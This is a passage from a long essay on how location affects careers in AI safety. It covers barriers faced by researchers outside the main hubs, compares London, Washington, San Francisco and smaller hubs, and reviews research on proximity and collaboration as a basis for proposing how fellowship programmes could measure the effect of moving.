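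Some barriers are also easier than others to overcome alone. The writer thinks foreign credentials are among the easier ones because a portfolio can make up for them. It might include a small reproducible benchmark, a governance memo, or a translated safety resource with notes on the concepts that don't translate directly. This fits Anthropic's advice to put independent work at the top of a CV. The writer has followed it by building evaluation datasets and tools in public, but doesn't report whether this has led to a job. Building a portfolio also adds to another barrier, the need to do unpaid work.

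On this account, the hardest barrier is the lack of a network, because researchers can't introduce themselves to people they don't know exist. Livestreams don't solve this, since they show remote viewers the talks, which are often public anyway, but not the corridor conversations that lead to work.

People in the rationalist and EA communities expect writers to state how confident they are, expose their assumptions and separate strong claims from weak ones. One writer values these habits but argues that they are partly a local style. In some intellectual traditions, authors show authority by pulling a subject together, and heavy hedging looks weak. Readers in Berkeley may mistake this difference in style for poor reasoning. Using a chatbot to correct an application's grammar won't necessarily solve this problem.

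As the writer says, all this comes from one person's experience, and the claim that the barriers reinforce one another is probably too strong for researchers. Most of the people MATS mentors ranked had no referee at an AI safety organisation, so many applicants get far in the selection process without contacts. One advantage can sometimes lead to another, since a funded trip can produce contacts and a remote mentor can supply a reference without any trip. The argument seems much stronger for mid-career generalists, who have fewer programmes to apply to and whose previous jobs are harder for an American employer to judge.

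Funders could test whether these barriers interlock by offering some borderline applicants a travel grant alone and others a travel grant with paid part-time work and introductions. If the barriers do interlock, the first group would do little better than people who got nothing.

### An English-speaking professional in Bangalore

A second account from 2026 helps separate the effects of distance from those of language, because its author lives in Bangalore but works in business software, an industry that runs largely in English. The author had no research background or ties to effective altruism, and had been reading about AI safety for about three months before finishing a career bootcamp run by the Centre for Effective Altruism in June.

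The author doesn't mention English as a problem. They found the field unusually lively and welcoming, but compared it to a fashionable neighbourhood full of cafés, most of which outsiders can discuss online but can't enter. The momentum from the bootcamp was hard to keep up afterwards. People seemed to share many opportunities in private conversations, and the author couldn't find where the generalist jobs were. Others in the cohort, some from poorer countries, had independently said similar things.

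This looks a lot like the Russian speaker's complaint about networks, but it comes from someone without the language problem, which suggests that better English alone wouldn't have got the Russian speaker in. But the author was also a newcomer looking for generalist work, which is hard to find even in Berkeley, and would need a visa for either hub. Three months is also a short time. Someone in Manchester with the same CV might have described much the same difficulties, apart from the visa.

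The author also thought that the community's diversity efforts had focused on race and gender, and much less on geography, class and where people went to university. A programme could look diverse on the usual measures and still draw nearly everyone from a few dozen universities.

### Remedies and their results

Organisations have tried to help with each barrier separately, and have published very little about the results. Translating an introductory course cuts the reading time that Amano's team measured, and lets people find out with less effort whether the subject interests them. To go much further they still need English, because the papers, job interviews and mentoring are mostly in English. A good translated course would therefore need to prepare people to work in English, perhaps by teaching the field's vocabulary in both languages. There seems to be no published comparison of outcomes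 for people who took a course in their own language and people who took it in English.

Regional cohorts give learners people to talk to as well as material. ML4Good, a series of short in-person technical bootcamps that began in France, has since run in several other countries, so participants don't have to pay for a trip to the US. The Bangalore author's experience suggests that a cohort can bring people up to speed within weeks, but when it ends they are back in a city without AI safety employers. The author has started a small project to arrange curated introductions between people who wouldn't otherwise meet, but it has no results yet. The Russian speaker proposes office hours, mentors for people outside the hubs, and groups organised by language.

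Both of them would probably gain more from paid work than from another course. The Russian speaker suggests small, well-defined tasks that people can do alongside a job, such as an evaluation or a translation. A funder who pays $1,000 for a finished piece of work risks much less than one who pays for six months of study, which may reassure funders who don't want to spend scarce money on unproven people. The worker then has something to show and someone who can vouch for it.

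Travel grants are the most direct remedy for distance. Nobody has reported whether any of Kidd's eight conference grants led to a job or a collaboration, though the recipients could easily say. Larger funding did more for Cecil Abungu, but it took two grants.

Even a large travel grant doesn't help someone who can't get a visa in time. Funders could pay the visa fee as soon as they approve a trip and book the flight only when the visa arrives. Conference organisers could send people who need visas their invitation letters months before everyone else, at almost no cost.

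## Do the hubs that grew after 2022 offer the same access?

People who can't get an American visa, or who don't want to live in Berkeley, have more places to choose from than they did in 2022. LISA opened in London in September 2023, and Mox opened in San Francisco in February 2025. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* counts more than 100 in-person AI safety communities worldwide for AISafety.com, a directory of the field.

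Many of those communities are student societies or discussion groups, which can't offer jobs. A stricter test of a hub is whether someone could enter the field there, lose their first job and find another without moving away. That requires mentors and more than one employer, and a shared office makes it easier to meet both. Local funders help too, but they aren't essential because grants can come from anywhere. Lyptus Research in Sydney, for example, got its funding from a regrantor on another continent.

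London offers the same access, and Washington does for policy work. San Francisco does too, partly because Berkeley is so close. The other places we have enough evidence to judge can train people, but most seem to have too few employers to keep them.

### London

#### LISA

Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who set up LISA, gave several reasons for choosing London. It was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. Many researchers and engineers there wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. Officials and researchers could reach one another within 30 minutes, and immigration rules made it easier to bring groups of trainees to Britain than to America. The founders were asking for support when they wrote this, but the later growth of London's employers bears out much of it.

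LISA was also meant to give researchers a place to keep working alongside colleagues after their training, until they found a job or started an organisation. Its founders had seen strong researchers finish MATS or a relevant doctorate and still struggle to find work because there were so few jobs.

LISA's first tenants included Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and Leap Labs, an interpretability start-up. ARENA's technical course and the MATS extension also ran there. By early 2025, LISA was hosting more programmes, including Pivotal Research, LASR Labs and Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. Its individual members came from more than 50 other organisations and universities. LISA had five full-time staff running the office and was advertising for its first chief executive.

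Open Philanthropy paid for much of this. It gave £640,000 over two years for the London coworking space. It also made two grants for general support, £563,600 and then £1,268,000 in March 2025, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). The three grants total about £2.5 million, or $3.2 million at the exchange rates Open Philanthropy used. The Lightcone Offices cost about $3 million and lasted 19 months, while LISA has been open for more than three years. But LISA also charges residents and may have received other grants, so these figures don't show which office was cheaper to run.

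An unknown researcher probably won't find LISA much easier to join than Constellation. For residents, the founders planned to admit mostly people with a record of good AI safety research or "a convincing reference", and to ask MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers about applicants. They also looked for "cultural fit". In its early months, the office advertised only by word of mouth.

LISA's terms are more flexible, however. It hosts a limited number of short-term visitors for free, charges long-term residents according to their circumstances, and invites people who can't pay to get in touch. One of its founders expected many members to be visitors from America or Europe, or experts living in Britain who would come in once or twice a week. Someone in Bristol could therefore use the office without paying London rent.

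#### Getting in through a course

People without a track record are more likely to get into the building through one of its courses. LASR Labs runs a 13-week programme there in which teams of three or four write a research paper under an experienced supervisor. Past participants have included undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. The programme pays £15,000 and covers food and flights. The £15,000 is about $6,500 a month at $1.30 to the pound, which is close to the MATS stipend, but MATS also covers housing.

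Unlike MATS, LASR helps participants without the right to work in Britain get a visa through the Government Authorised Exchange scheme. A Brazilian or Indian applicant who wants to train in London therefore has more reason to apply to LASR than to MATS.

LASR's supervisors come from organisations that hire. Of the nine supervisors LASR names from its current and previous cohorts, three work at AISI, three have ties to Google DeepMind and one works at Apollo. Participants therefore spend three months showing what they can do to someone whose colleagues may be recruiting a few miles away. LASR says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but this figure has the same weaknesses as the rates MATS and Astra report.

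#### Employers

AISI has made the biggest difference to London as a place to work on AI safety. It has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, equal to about a sixth of McAleese's worldwide estimate. Its researchers test whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks, look for ways around safeguards, and study alignment and control, so people with different skills can apply. It has also recruited senior people from elsewhere, including its chief technology officer, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

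AISI has also attracted people who could have gone to California. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads a team there that tries to break the safeguards on AI models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that after Harvard he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He is only one example, and newspapers pick striking people to profile, but no visa problem or family tie explains his choice.

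Government funding is increasing for now, though it could be cut. The October 2026 Budget included another £120 million for AISI, nearly twice its yearly budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents caused by rogue AI agents. The unit could also hire people with AISI's skills.

The AI companies are growing in London as well. Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base* reports that in April 2026 each company employed about 200 people there, and that Anthropic was taking an office for 800 people and OpenAI one for more than 500. Both new offices are around King's Cross, near Google DeepMind and GovAI. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reports that British officials had courted Anthropic after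 its dispute with the US government over military use of its models.

Most of the new staff won't work on safety. If the companies filled every desk and 5% of the 900 extra people were safety researchers, that would add 45 safety jobs, about half the number of fellows MATS supported in summer 2025. The 5% is a guess, and the companies may not fill the offices for years. But even 45 jobs would matter in a city where AISI and Apollo recruit from the same pool of candidates.

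#### What London lacks

London's weak point is funding. LISA's largest known donor has its headquarters in San Francisco. AISI can offer more than £15 million in grants, but these support outside research, so they don't replace the small awards that let someone study for six months. A Londoner can apply online to the same funders as someone in the Bay Area but is less likely to meet their staff in person.

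LISA has close links with Berkeley. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, lists six trustees, including Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. These links can help a LISA member whose work a trustee has noticed. They also mean that some of the same people influence who gets in at both hubs.

### Washington

Someone who works on AI policy can build a whole career in Washington. The city has think tanks and fellowships, and congressional offices and federal agencies also employ people in the field, so an analyst who loses one job can apply for several others without moving.

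Technical researchers have fewer options in Washington. Mint's *AI oversight*, a newspaper opinion piece, puts the budget of the US agency equivalent to AISI at $10 million a year, less than an eighth of AISI's. Many government jobs there are also closed to foreigners. Washington doesn't seem to have a shared office as well known as LISA or Constellation, but policy people may need one less because they already meet at hearings, briefings and receptions.

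### San Francisco and Mox

San Francisco has had employers and funders for years, but it lacked somewhere for people outside those organisations to work and meet. The team behind Mox wanted to bring the AI safety and EA communities together with the city's technology companies, using Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR.Labs as models. Mox took on more than 40 members in its first six weeks.

By early 2026, Mox had 183 members, 15 private offices and 40,000 square feet of space, and 50 to 80 people came in on a typical day. It held 377 events in its first year, some of them regular meetups for effective altruists and blog readers. It had also hosted five residential programmes, including a fellowship on AI for human reasoning with 30 participants and two rounds of an accelerator for safety start-ups.

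Mox costs about $130,000 a month to run, or roughly $710 per member, compared with a little over $1,100 per permanent user at the Lightcone Offices. But many Mox members don't come in every day, and the cost per person who actually turns up is about $2,000.

Donors cover less of Mox's costs than they do at the Berkeley offices. Memberships, private offices and programmes brought in about $100,000 a month, and in early 2026 Mox had only a few months' cash left before it raised $450,000. A space that needs rent has a reason to accept newcomers who can pay, whoever they know, but it also has to accept tenants with little connection to AI safety. Austin Chen, a Mox founder, admitted in the comments on Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF* that the team spent much of its time looking for ways to pay the bills, such as leasing offices to technology start-ups.

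Joel Becker, the regrantor who backed Lyptus, argued in the same comments that Constellation should move to San Francisco, where the AI companies are. He expected it would then become the main meeting place for safety work. He also pointed out that Mox did little to bring in staff from those companies, for example by holding happy hours for them. Becker disclosed that he lived with Chen and with Mox's director, Rachel Shu, so his praise for Mox is weaker evidence than his criticism. Chen agreed on both points, but had gathered from people at Constellation that they were unlikely to move soon. Shu thought the two offices weren't competing, since each served its own city.

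For most job-seekers, San Francisco and Berkeley are a single hub. The train between them takes about half an hour, so someone can live in one and work in the other. Staff of several Berkeley groups can drop in at Mox, in San Francisco. Mox also invites people who work on AI safety elsewhere, especially in Washington and London, to get in touch when they visit. The choice of city probably matters more to founders. Finn Metz, who ran the start-up accelerator at Mox, said it had mattered a lot to get set up quickly in San Francisco rather than default to Berkeley.

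Neither Mox nor its residents have published figures on how many people found jobs or grants through it. The testimonials mostly praise the people and the conversations. One founder preferred it to the start-up programme Y Combinator, but his company builds a preschool for robots, so his experience may not reflect how well Mox helps people into AI safety careers.

### Cambridge and Boston

Cambridge, England, has good AI safety training but few employers. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a network of students and professionals, runs research and educational programmes, and ERA brings in fellows. The university employs some researchers, but anyone who wants a job outside a university will soon be looking for one in London.

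Trains from Cambridge reach King's Cross in about 50 minutes, and the two cities already share some social events. LISA advertised a *Dine & Align* dinner for 30 fellows from ERA and a Cambridge programme on AI and biosecurity, and 61 people went. Cambridge works well as a cheaper place to train within reach of London, and Oxford could too.

Boston has student groups at Harvard, MIT and Boston University, and a nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supports research and training. The universities are the main employers. Someone with a doctorate who is willing to wait through academic hiring could stay, but an engineer or programme manager would find few AI safety jobs there. Davies went from Harvard to London, and classmates who wanted to work at an AI company would more likely have gone to San Francisco.

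### Places outside the United States and Britain

The best list of groups elsewhere is AISafety.com's *Communities* (2026). It describes what each group does and how active it is, but has no founding dates, budgets, membership numbers or information on where members go next. There is therefore much less evidence about these groups than about London. Five cities stand out because they have more than a discussion group.

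**Singapore** has the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which provides coworking space and runs regular talks, hackathons and networking events. The government also has an AI safety institute. Singapore therefore meets two parts of the test, a shared office and a possible employer, but there is little sign yet of enough other jobs for people to move between employers.

**Zurich** may be the strongest of the five. A group at ETH Zurich, the technical university, runs courses, seminars and research projects. The coworking space PEAKS serves people working on AI safety or effective altruism. Anthropic and OpenAI have research offices in the city.

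**Sydney** has free office space at the University of Sydney for people working on AI safety, with a weekly meetup. It also has one young group, Lyptus, which isn't enough to create a job market.

**Paris** has a community of technical and governance researchers and a French-language online group. The nonprofit Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA is based there. 80,000 Hours' *Meet people* lists an annual conference in the city run by IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. For someone who can't travel to California, it may be the cheapest way to meet senior people.

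**Prague** has been a meeting place for longer than the other newer hubs. Before the pandemic, the Center for Applied Rationality ran several workshops a year there and trained a group of Czech instructors, according to *Location Discussion Takeaways*. Citizens of other EU countries can move to Prague much more easily than to the US. The city also has a research group at Charles University, led by Jan Kulveit, who previously worked at FHI in Oxford.

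The list includes many other groups. Moscow has a physical space called the Monoid AI Safety Hub, Tokyo has a monthly study group, and a group in Buenos Aires runs courses and reading clubs for students. The professional who wrote about entering the field from Bangalore struggled to find a way in, even though the city's technology industry is much bigger than Prague's.

The table applies the test to all of these places except the last few. The judgements in the final column are based on the evidence above and are most uncertain for the five cities outside the US and Britain.

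| Place | Main employers | Shared office | Could someone change jobs without leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | AISI, AI companies, Apollo, GovAI | LISA | Yes |
| Washington | Government, think tanks | None as well known | Yes, in policy |
| San Francisco | AI companies, nonprofits nearby | Mox | Yes |
| Cambridge | The university | LISA is an hour away | Mostly by commuting to London |
| Boston | Universities | Mainly student groups | Within academia |
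| Zurich | ETH, AI companies | PEAKS | Perhaps, for technical researchers |
| Singapore | Government institute | Singapore AI Safety Hub | Probably not |
| Sydney | The university, Lyptus | Free university office | Probably not |
| Paris | A nonprofit, universities | Not clear | Sometimes |
| Prague | A university group | Not clear | Probably not |

### Why it's hard to move a hub

MIRI considered leaving Berkeley in 2020, after the pandemic had sent people home. Its main options were the Toronto area and a part of rural New Hampshire within a couple of hours' drive of Boston. MIRI was still discussing the move in May 2021 but never moved.

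*Location Discussion Takeaways* explains why an organisation in a hub can't easily leave by itself. MIRI shared a staff member with the Center for Applied Rationality, which did much of the administration for LessWrong. When people in the community drew diagrams of who knew whom, everyone was always connected. Any group that left would have separated friends, spouses and colleagues.

Those who stayed behind could not easily follow later, either. A new location needed jobs for perhaps 200 more people, at salaries they would accept. Most of the Americans would have needed visas for Canada. The people most willing to live somewhere remote were likely to be older and already married, and moving them would have taken experienced colleagues away from the younger ones. The author wanted any new site to be in a large city or college town within two hours' drive of an international airport.

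The author recommended Oxford if the community had to leave America, largely because FHI had kept people there for years. If everyone had taken that advice, they would have lost both FHI and GovAI within five years. Choosing a city for a single institute is risky, even one as well regarded as FHI was.

### Why it's hard to copy one

The EA Hotel opened in 2018 in Blackpool, a seaside town in north-west England. Its founder, Greg Colbourn, bought a former hotel and offered free or cheap room and board to people studying or working on EA projects, including AI safety. Residents avoided most of the rent that uses up a newcomer's savings in Berkeley.

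The hotel in Blackpool is cheap enough for people to stay until they have learned something difficult, and *Location Discussion Takeaways* praised its "quiet focus". But employers don't seem to have set up in Blackpool. Residents who finish a good project still have to show it to people who live elsewhere, so a stay at the hotel is more like a cheap sabbatical than living in a smaller version of Berkeley.

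LISA succeeded for almost the opposite reasons. It opened in London, an expensive city that already had Google DeepMind, many engineers and a government that had just started hiring AI researchers, and the office connected them. People starting hubs in other cities can provide similar desks and lunches for a few hundred thousand pounds a year, but they can't recreate the employers nearby.

### Should the field spread out?

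In 2022, one member of the EA community argued, with about 70% confidence, that American effective altruism should be centred between Boston and Washington instead of in the Bay Area. The East Coast has more leading universities, is close to federal policymakers and important biosecurity work, and has working hours that overlap more with those in Europe and Africa. A flight from London takes about eight hours to New York and 11 to San Francisco. The same person accepted that AI safety organisations might be best off staying in California.

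Others replied that Boston, New York and Washington don't make up a single hub, because people in different cities can't easily meet every week. Moving the big funders would also take weeks or months of staff time. A place becomes more useful to everyone there as more organisations join, so each organisation has a reason to stay even if all of them would be better off somewhere else.

Several people who favour more hubs aren't proposing to move the old one. Fox and colleagues argued that AI safety is too young for anyone to know which research will work, and that supporting a wide range of approaches makes it less likely that they will all fail. Extra hubs in other countries also protect the field against a bad decision by one government. If an American court allowed the $100,000 H-1B fee again, employers with a London office could hire foreigners there.

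The disagreement depends a lot on whether a new hub attracts people who would otherwise have moved to an old one. If it does, it divides the same researchers between two cities, and each researcher has fewer colleagues nearby. But if they would have stayed at home and taken another kind of job, the field gains them. LISA's founders believed this was true of many Londoners, and visa rules make it likely for many foreigners too. The argument is weaker for a second American hub, because anyone who can legally work in Boston can also work in Berkeley.

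Smaller hubs may make it easier for newcomers to meet people, though they have fewer jobs. One person who preferred Boston's social scene thought it was less hierarchical than the Bay Area's, where everyone could see who had access to the best offices. They thought this was because Boston was less of a hub, and expected a similar hierarchy to appear if it became as busy as Berkeley.

### Do new hubs keep people?

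Many people who train in London seem to stay there. LISA's residents have gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, which all have staff in the city. LASR's alumni have joined AISI and Apollo, but also the EU's AI Office, Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI team that tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither LISA nor LASR says how many alumni went to each employer or where they now live, so these lists don't show what share stayed.

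People and organisations move in both directions between London and the Bay Area. Alexandra Souly joined AISI in London after an internship in Berkeley, while Apollo has opened an office in San Francisco. BlueDot, one of LISA's first tenants, appeared on Mox's list of private offices as "pending visa" before it moved its headquarters to San Francisco. BlueDot's staff trained in London and the organisation had room to grow there, but its leaders decided that California was the better base.

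The smaller places probably lose more people, because people often have to leave to get their second job in the field. Events can also move away. The Technical AI Safety Conference started in Tokyo, later expanded to Britain, and was due to hold its 2026 event in Oxford.

Losing members isn't always a failure for a local group. A student in Singapore who learns the basics at home, finds collaborators and then moves to London has spent far less than someone who went to Berkeley to find out whether they liked the work. Some people also go back, as Kulveit did when he built his group in Prague after working in Oxford. Anyone choosing between local groups can ask the organisers where last year's most active members work now.

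## How much of the advantage comes from the place, and how much from who moves there?

People in Berkeley and London may well win more AI safety jobs and grants than people elsewhere, but that could be true even if living there didn't help them. Someone who gives up a job and a flat to move is usually committed already. Many movers also have savings, a fellowship offer or friends in the city, which would have helped them anywhere. A difference between groups that comes from who joins them, rather than from what the groups do for their members, is called a selection effect.

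The hubs' offices and fellowships add to the selection effect by choosing people who were already likely to do well. But selection can also hide a real benefit of living near a hub. Employers are more willing to let experienced researchers work remotely, so an organisation's remote staff may outperform its office staff because they have more experience. Some people also move to a hub before they are ready for a job there, which lowers the hub's success rate.

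### An invented example

Suppose 200 people in a hub and 900 people elsewhere apply for similar jobs. Half of the hub applicants have relevant experience, compared with one in nine of the others.

| Applicants | Hired, in the hub | Hired, elsewhere | Hub rate divided by the other rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 25 of 100 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.25 |
| Inexperienced | 5 of 100 (5%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 1.25 |
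| All | 30 of 200 (15%) | 52 of 900 (5.8%) | 2.6 |

Among applicants with the same experience, those in the hub are 1.25 times as likely to get a job as those elsewhere. The ratio in the bottom row is 2.6 because it also reflects differences in experience. If half of the applicants elsewhere had been experienced, employers would have hired 12% of them. So 6.2 points of the 9.2-point gap come from the mix of applicants, and 3 points come from something else.

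At the ratio of 1.25, five more out of every 100 experienced people who moved would get jobs, compared with one more out of every 100 inexperienced people.

Even 1.25 may be too high, because "experienced" could cover both a student with one summer project and an engineer with ten years at Google. If the hub has more of the engineers, the true ratio could be 1.

It may also be too low, because some people may have gained their experience at the hub. Suppose 40 of the hub's 100 experienced applicants arrived as beginners and then did a fellowship there. At the rates in the table, employers would have hired ten of those 40, plus five of the 100 who were still inexperienced. That is 15 of the 140 who arrived as beginners, or 10.7%, against 4% of the beginners elsewhere. If nobody elsewhere had gained experience in the meantime, the ratio for beginners would be 2.7. A fair comparison therefore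 needs to group people by their experience before they moved.

### Laboratories that had to move

Researchers can separate the effect of a place from the effect of who moves there when something unrelated to people's talent or plans changes who is near whom. The studies that do this come from other fields, and most measure collaboration rather than jobs.

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied lab moves caused by asbestos removal at the Jussieu science campus in Paris. From 1997, a public body moved the labs in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard for where the scientists wanted to be. The moves put 383 pairs of labs in the same building for the first time and separated 248 pairs that had been neighbours.

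Before the moves, labs in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to work together as labs in different buildings. During the moves, when labs had little choice of neighbours, the difference was only 14%, which could have been chance. Much of the original advantage presumably came from labs settling near people they already wanted to work with.

Sharing a building still seems to have had an effect. Catalini also compared each pair of labs with itself before and after a move. Only 0.4% of pairs collaborated in any given year, and moving into the same building raised a pair's chance by about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely. The joint papers first appeared at least two years after the move, though work on them must have begun earlier. Collaboration didn't rise before the moves, so it's unlikely that labs had arranged to be near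 partners they were already working with.

Separating labs had no significant effect on whether they collaborated. This may help explain the low 14% figure, since some of the pairs in different buildings were former neighbours who still worked together. But the separated labs gradually cited fewer of the same papers, so they were probably learning less from each other.

Neighbours also replaced other partners, so a lab that gained a collaborator next door didn't necessarily collaborate more overall. During the moves, the share of a lab's on-campus work that it did with other labs in its building rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the share with labs in other buildings fell by 3.7 points.

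### Ninety minutes at Harvard

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) dealt with selection more directly in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* by assigning researchers to meetings at random. They worked with staff of an $800,000 grant programme on medical imaging at Harvard Medical School. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012, and 402 researchers took part. The organisers assigned each of them at random to a room of 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes looking at posters of one another's ideas. Applications were due about five weeks later.

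Of the pairs who had been in different rooms on the same night, 0.16% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28% of those who had shared a room. That 75% increase reflects 19 pairs applying together when about 11 would have been expected without the meeting, and it is at the edge of statistical significance. Someone who met 33 people in a room gained roughly a 4% chance of one extra joint application.

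After the events, everyone received a booklet with all the participants' contact details and posters, and Harvard already had a searchable online directory of its researchers. If meeting in person still made a difference, a directory such as Talent Commons may not fully replace introductions. But two-thirds of the applications included only one person from the events, so most applicants either found partners elsewhere or already had them.

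### A conference that didn't happen

In 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) uses the published programme to identify who would have met. It compares later collaborations among these people with those among participants in earlier meetings and in a similar conference that went ahead, covering 17,467 academics.

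The cancellation made participants 16% less likely to write a paper with someone else on the programme. The fall was clearest among people from different universities, who had fewer other chances to meet. But the total number of papers participants published didn't detectably fall. There is some evidence that they found other co-authors instead, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

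The political scientists' job searches are more relevant to AI safety careers. Universities also interview candidates at the meeting, and the hurricane cancelled those interviews too. Even so, the proportion of candidates who found academic posts that year was exactly the same as in the years before and after. Universities presumably had the same number of posts to fill and found other ways to interview people. The figure doesn't show whether the same candidates got jobs as would have if the meeting had gone ahead, and those who relied on it to become known could have lost jobs to people with better-connected supervisors.

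Attending a conference can also bring work to people's attention. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020), which uses the same cancellation, found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

### Inventors in large clusters

The studies above concern buildings, rooms and a single event, but moving to Berkeley means moving to another city. The best-known evidence about that comes from American inventors. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 of them. The ten largest clusters accounted for 69% of inventors in computer science and 77% of those in semiconductors. Moretti concluded that inventors who moved to a city with more people in their field produced more and better patents. In the main estimate, doubling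 a cluster's size is associated with about 5% more patents per inventor.

This used to look like good evidence that a place can make people more productive, but it is now much weaker. Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, a comment on the paper, re-examined the two tests meant to rule out selection and other explanations. The first test followed inventors before and after they moved, but Moretti's model didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving. When Wiebe corrected this, the effect disappeared. The second test used changes in the number of inventors in other cities, but a coding error made it compare different cities instead of following the same city over time. The corrected result wasn't statistically significant.

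Wiebe's comment doesn't rule out an effect of clusters, because patent records can give the wrong date or place for a move, which would make a real effect harder to detect. Cluster size and patents are still correlated, but this may be because more productive people live in larger clusters, which also explained most of the gap in the invented example. Wiebe also found that patents in larger clusters received fewer citations once the calculation was corrected.

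The *American Economic Review*, which had published the original paper, accepted the comment. Wiebe explains in *Moretti replication published in AER* that the work began as a small job for Coefficient Giving, which was relying on Moretti's paper for its housing policy grants. Coefficient Giving is also AI safety's largest funder, but it did not pay for this check of a claim about hubs as part of its AI safety work.

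### Engineers who sit together

The best evidence on how beginners learn from people nearby comes from a large American online retailer. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023; working paper, revised June 2026) studies the company's software engineers before and after its offices closed in 2020. Before the closure, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team was split often depended on whether there was a free desk nearby when a new colleague joined.

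Engineers at the firm review one another's code before it goes live. When the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat together received 23.9% more comments on their code than those on split teams. Most of this advantage vanished once everyone worked from home, and sitting near teammates increased feedback by an estimated 18.3%. Comments from people on other teams showed no similar change, which makes it less likely that the engineers who sat together received more comments because they needed more help.

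Sitting near teammates helped new and young engineers most, but experienced engineers, who had to give them feedback, wrote less code.

Teams separated by a ten-minute walk exchanged no more feedback than teams spread across several states. Engineers who sat in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback with each other when even one teammate was in another building, because the whole team then tended to meet by video.

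Some evidence suggests that this affects careers. While the offices were closed, engineers who had trained on teams that sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs. Across the US, between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment rose faster among young graduates than older ones in jobs that people can do remotely, but not in other jobs. Emanuel and colleagues attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. That figure is much less certain than the one for feedback, because it comes from comparing whole occupations, which differ in many other ways. However, the pattern appeared before generative AI spread and remained after adjusting for exposure to it.

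### Does distance matter less than it used to?

Online communication reduces the advantage of place in some respects. Campos and colleagues cite earlier research showing that universities collaborated more with one another after an early computer network connected them, and that being at a top university came to matter less for a researcher's productivity. Studies of remote work also often find that experienced staff get at least as much done at home as in the office.

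These findings seem to conflict with the retailer's results largely because the studies measure different things and look at different people. Emanuel and colleagues note that the studies favourable to remote work mostly measure how much work experienced people do, whereas studies of quality or of less experienced workers tend to be less favourable. Someone who already knows the job can save time by working from home, but a beginner may lose the chance to ask nearby colleagues questions.

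Being close also seems to be very important for starting relationships but much less so for continuing them, according to Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. This fits the Paris labs, where separation didn't clearly reduce collaboration. However, Campos and colleagues also cite a survey in which most collaborators worked in the same place or once had, so the internet hasn't removed the need to meet somewhere first.

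### What carries over to AI safety

The finding about first meetings probably applies to AI safety. Its employers and grantmakers say they find people easier to assess if they already know them, so who meets whom should affect who gets hired or funded. The effect could be larger than in political science, where someone who misses one conference can find a co-author among thousands of other people. A newcomer to AI safety who meets none of the field's few dozen grantmakers has nobody equivalent to meet instead.

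However, people in AI safety do much of their arguing in public, on LessWrong and similar sites. A stranger can read the work of nearly everyone in the field, comment on it and perhaps get a reply, which makes first contact easier from a distance. The Harvard researchers had a directory, but they didn't have a comparable habit of discussing unfinished ideas with strangers online.

The estimates from other fields can't be applied directly to an AI safety job search. A 75% increase in a 0.16% chance that two particular people collaborate doesn't imply a 75% increase in someone's chance of getting a job. The people in these studies also already worked in their professions, or at least presented at professional conferences. An unknown beginner might gain more because they start with no contacts, or less because senior people have little reason to work with them.

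The studies also conflict on which newcomers would gain most from meeting people. In Paris, collaboration increased mainly among labs that had been working on different subjects, presumably because labs in the same field already knew about each other. At Harvard, the effect was strongest between people in the same clinical area, and political scientists mostly gained partners who worked on related topics. A physicist moving into AI safety could therefore gain either more or less from a month in Berkeley than someone who already does interpretability research.

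The evidence on feedback should apply fairly well to junior technical staff, since much of their work is code that somebody has to check. It also suggests that mentors are scarce because helping beginners takes time from the researchers whose work organisations most want. In programmes that mix remote and in-person fellows, the fellows in the office may lose some of the benefit of being there if a few remote fellows cause every meeting to move online. No AI safety programme appears to have checked this.

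If an organisation can fund only two researchers, living nearby may help someone get one of the posts, but another applicant will then miss out. The field gains only if the organisation finds a better researcher or fills the post sooner. The field is more likely to gain in generalist jobs, where so few applicants are qualified that a residency could fill posts that would otherwise stay empty.

### How to test it

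AI safety organisations already have most of what they need to measure the effect of moving. They turn away many good applicants, keep detailed records, and run similar programmes several times a year.

#### Applicants just above and just below the line

The easiest test would compare applicants whom fellowship mentors narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar on average, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the fellowship.

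MATS would be a good place to try this, because its mentors rank more applicants than get offers. Staff could pair the lowest-ranked person with an offer in each stream with the highest-ranked person without one, then find out what both were doing 18 months later. If each cohort had 50 such pairs, three cohorts would provide 150. MATS could start with past cohorts, since it already has their application records.

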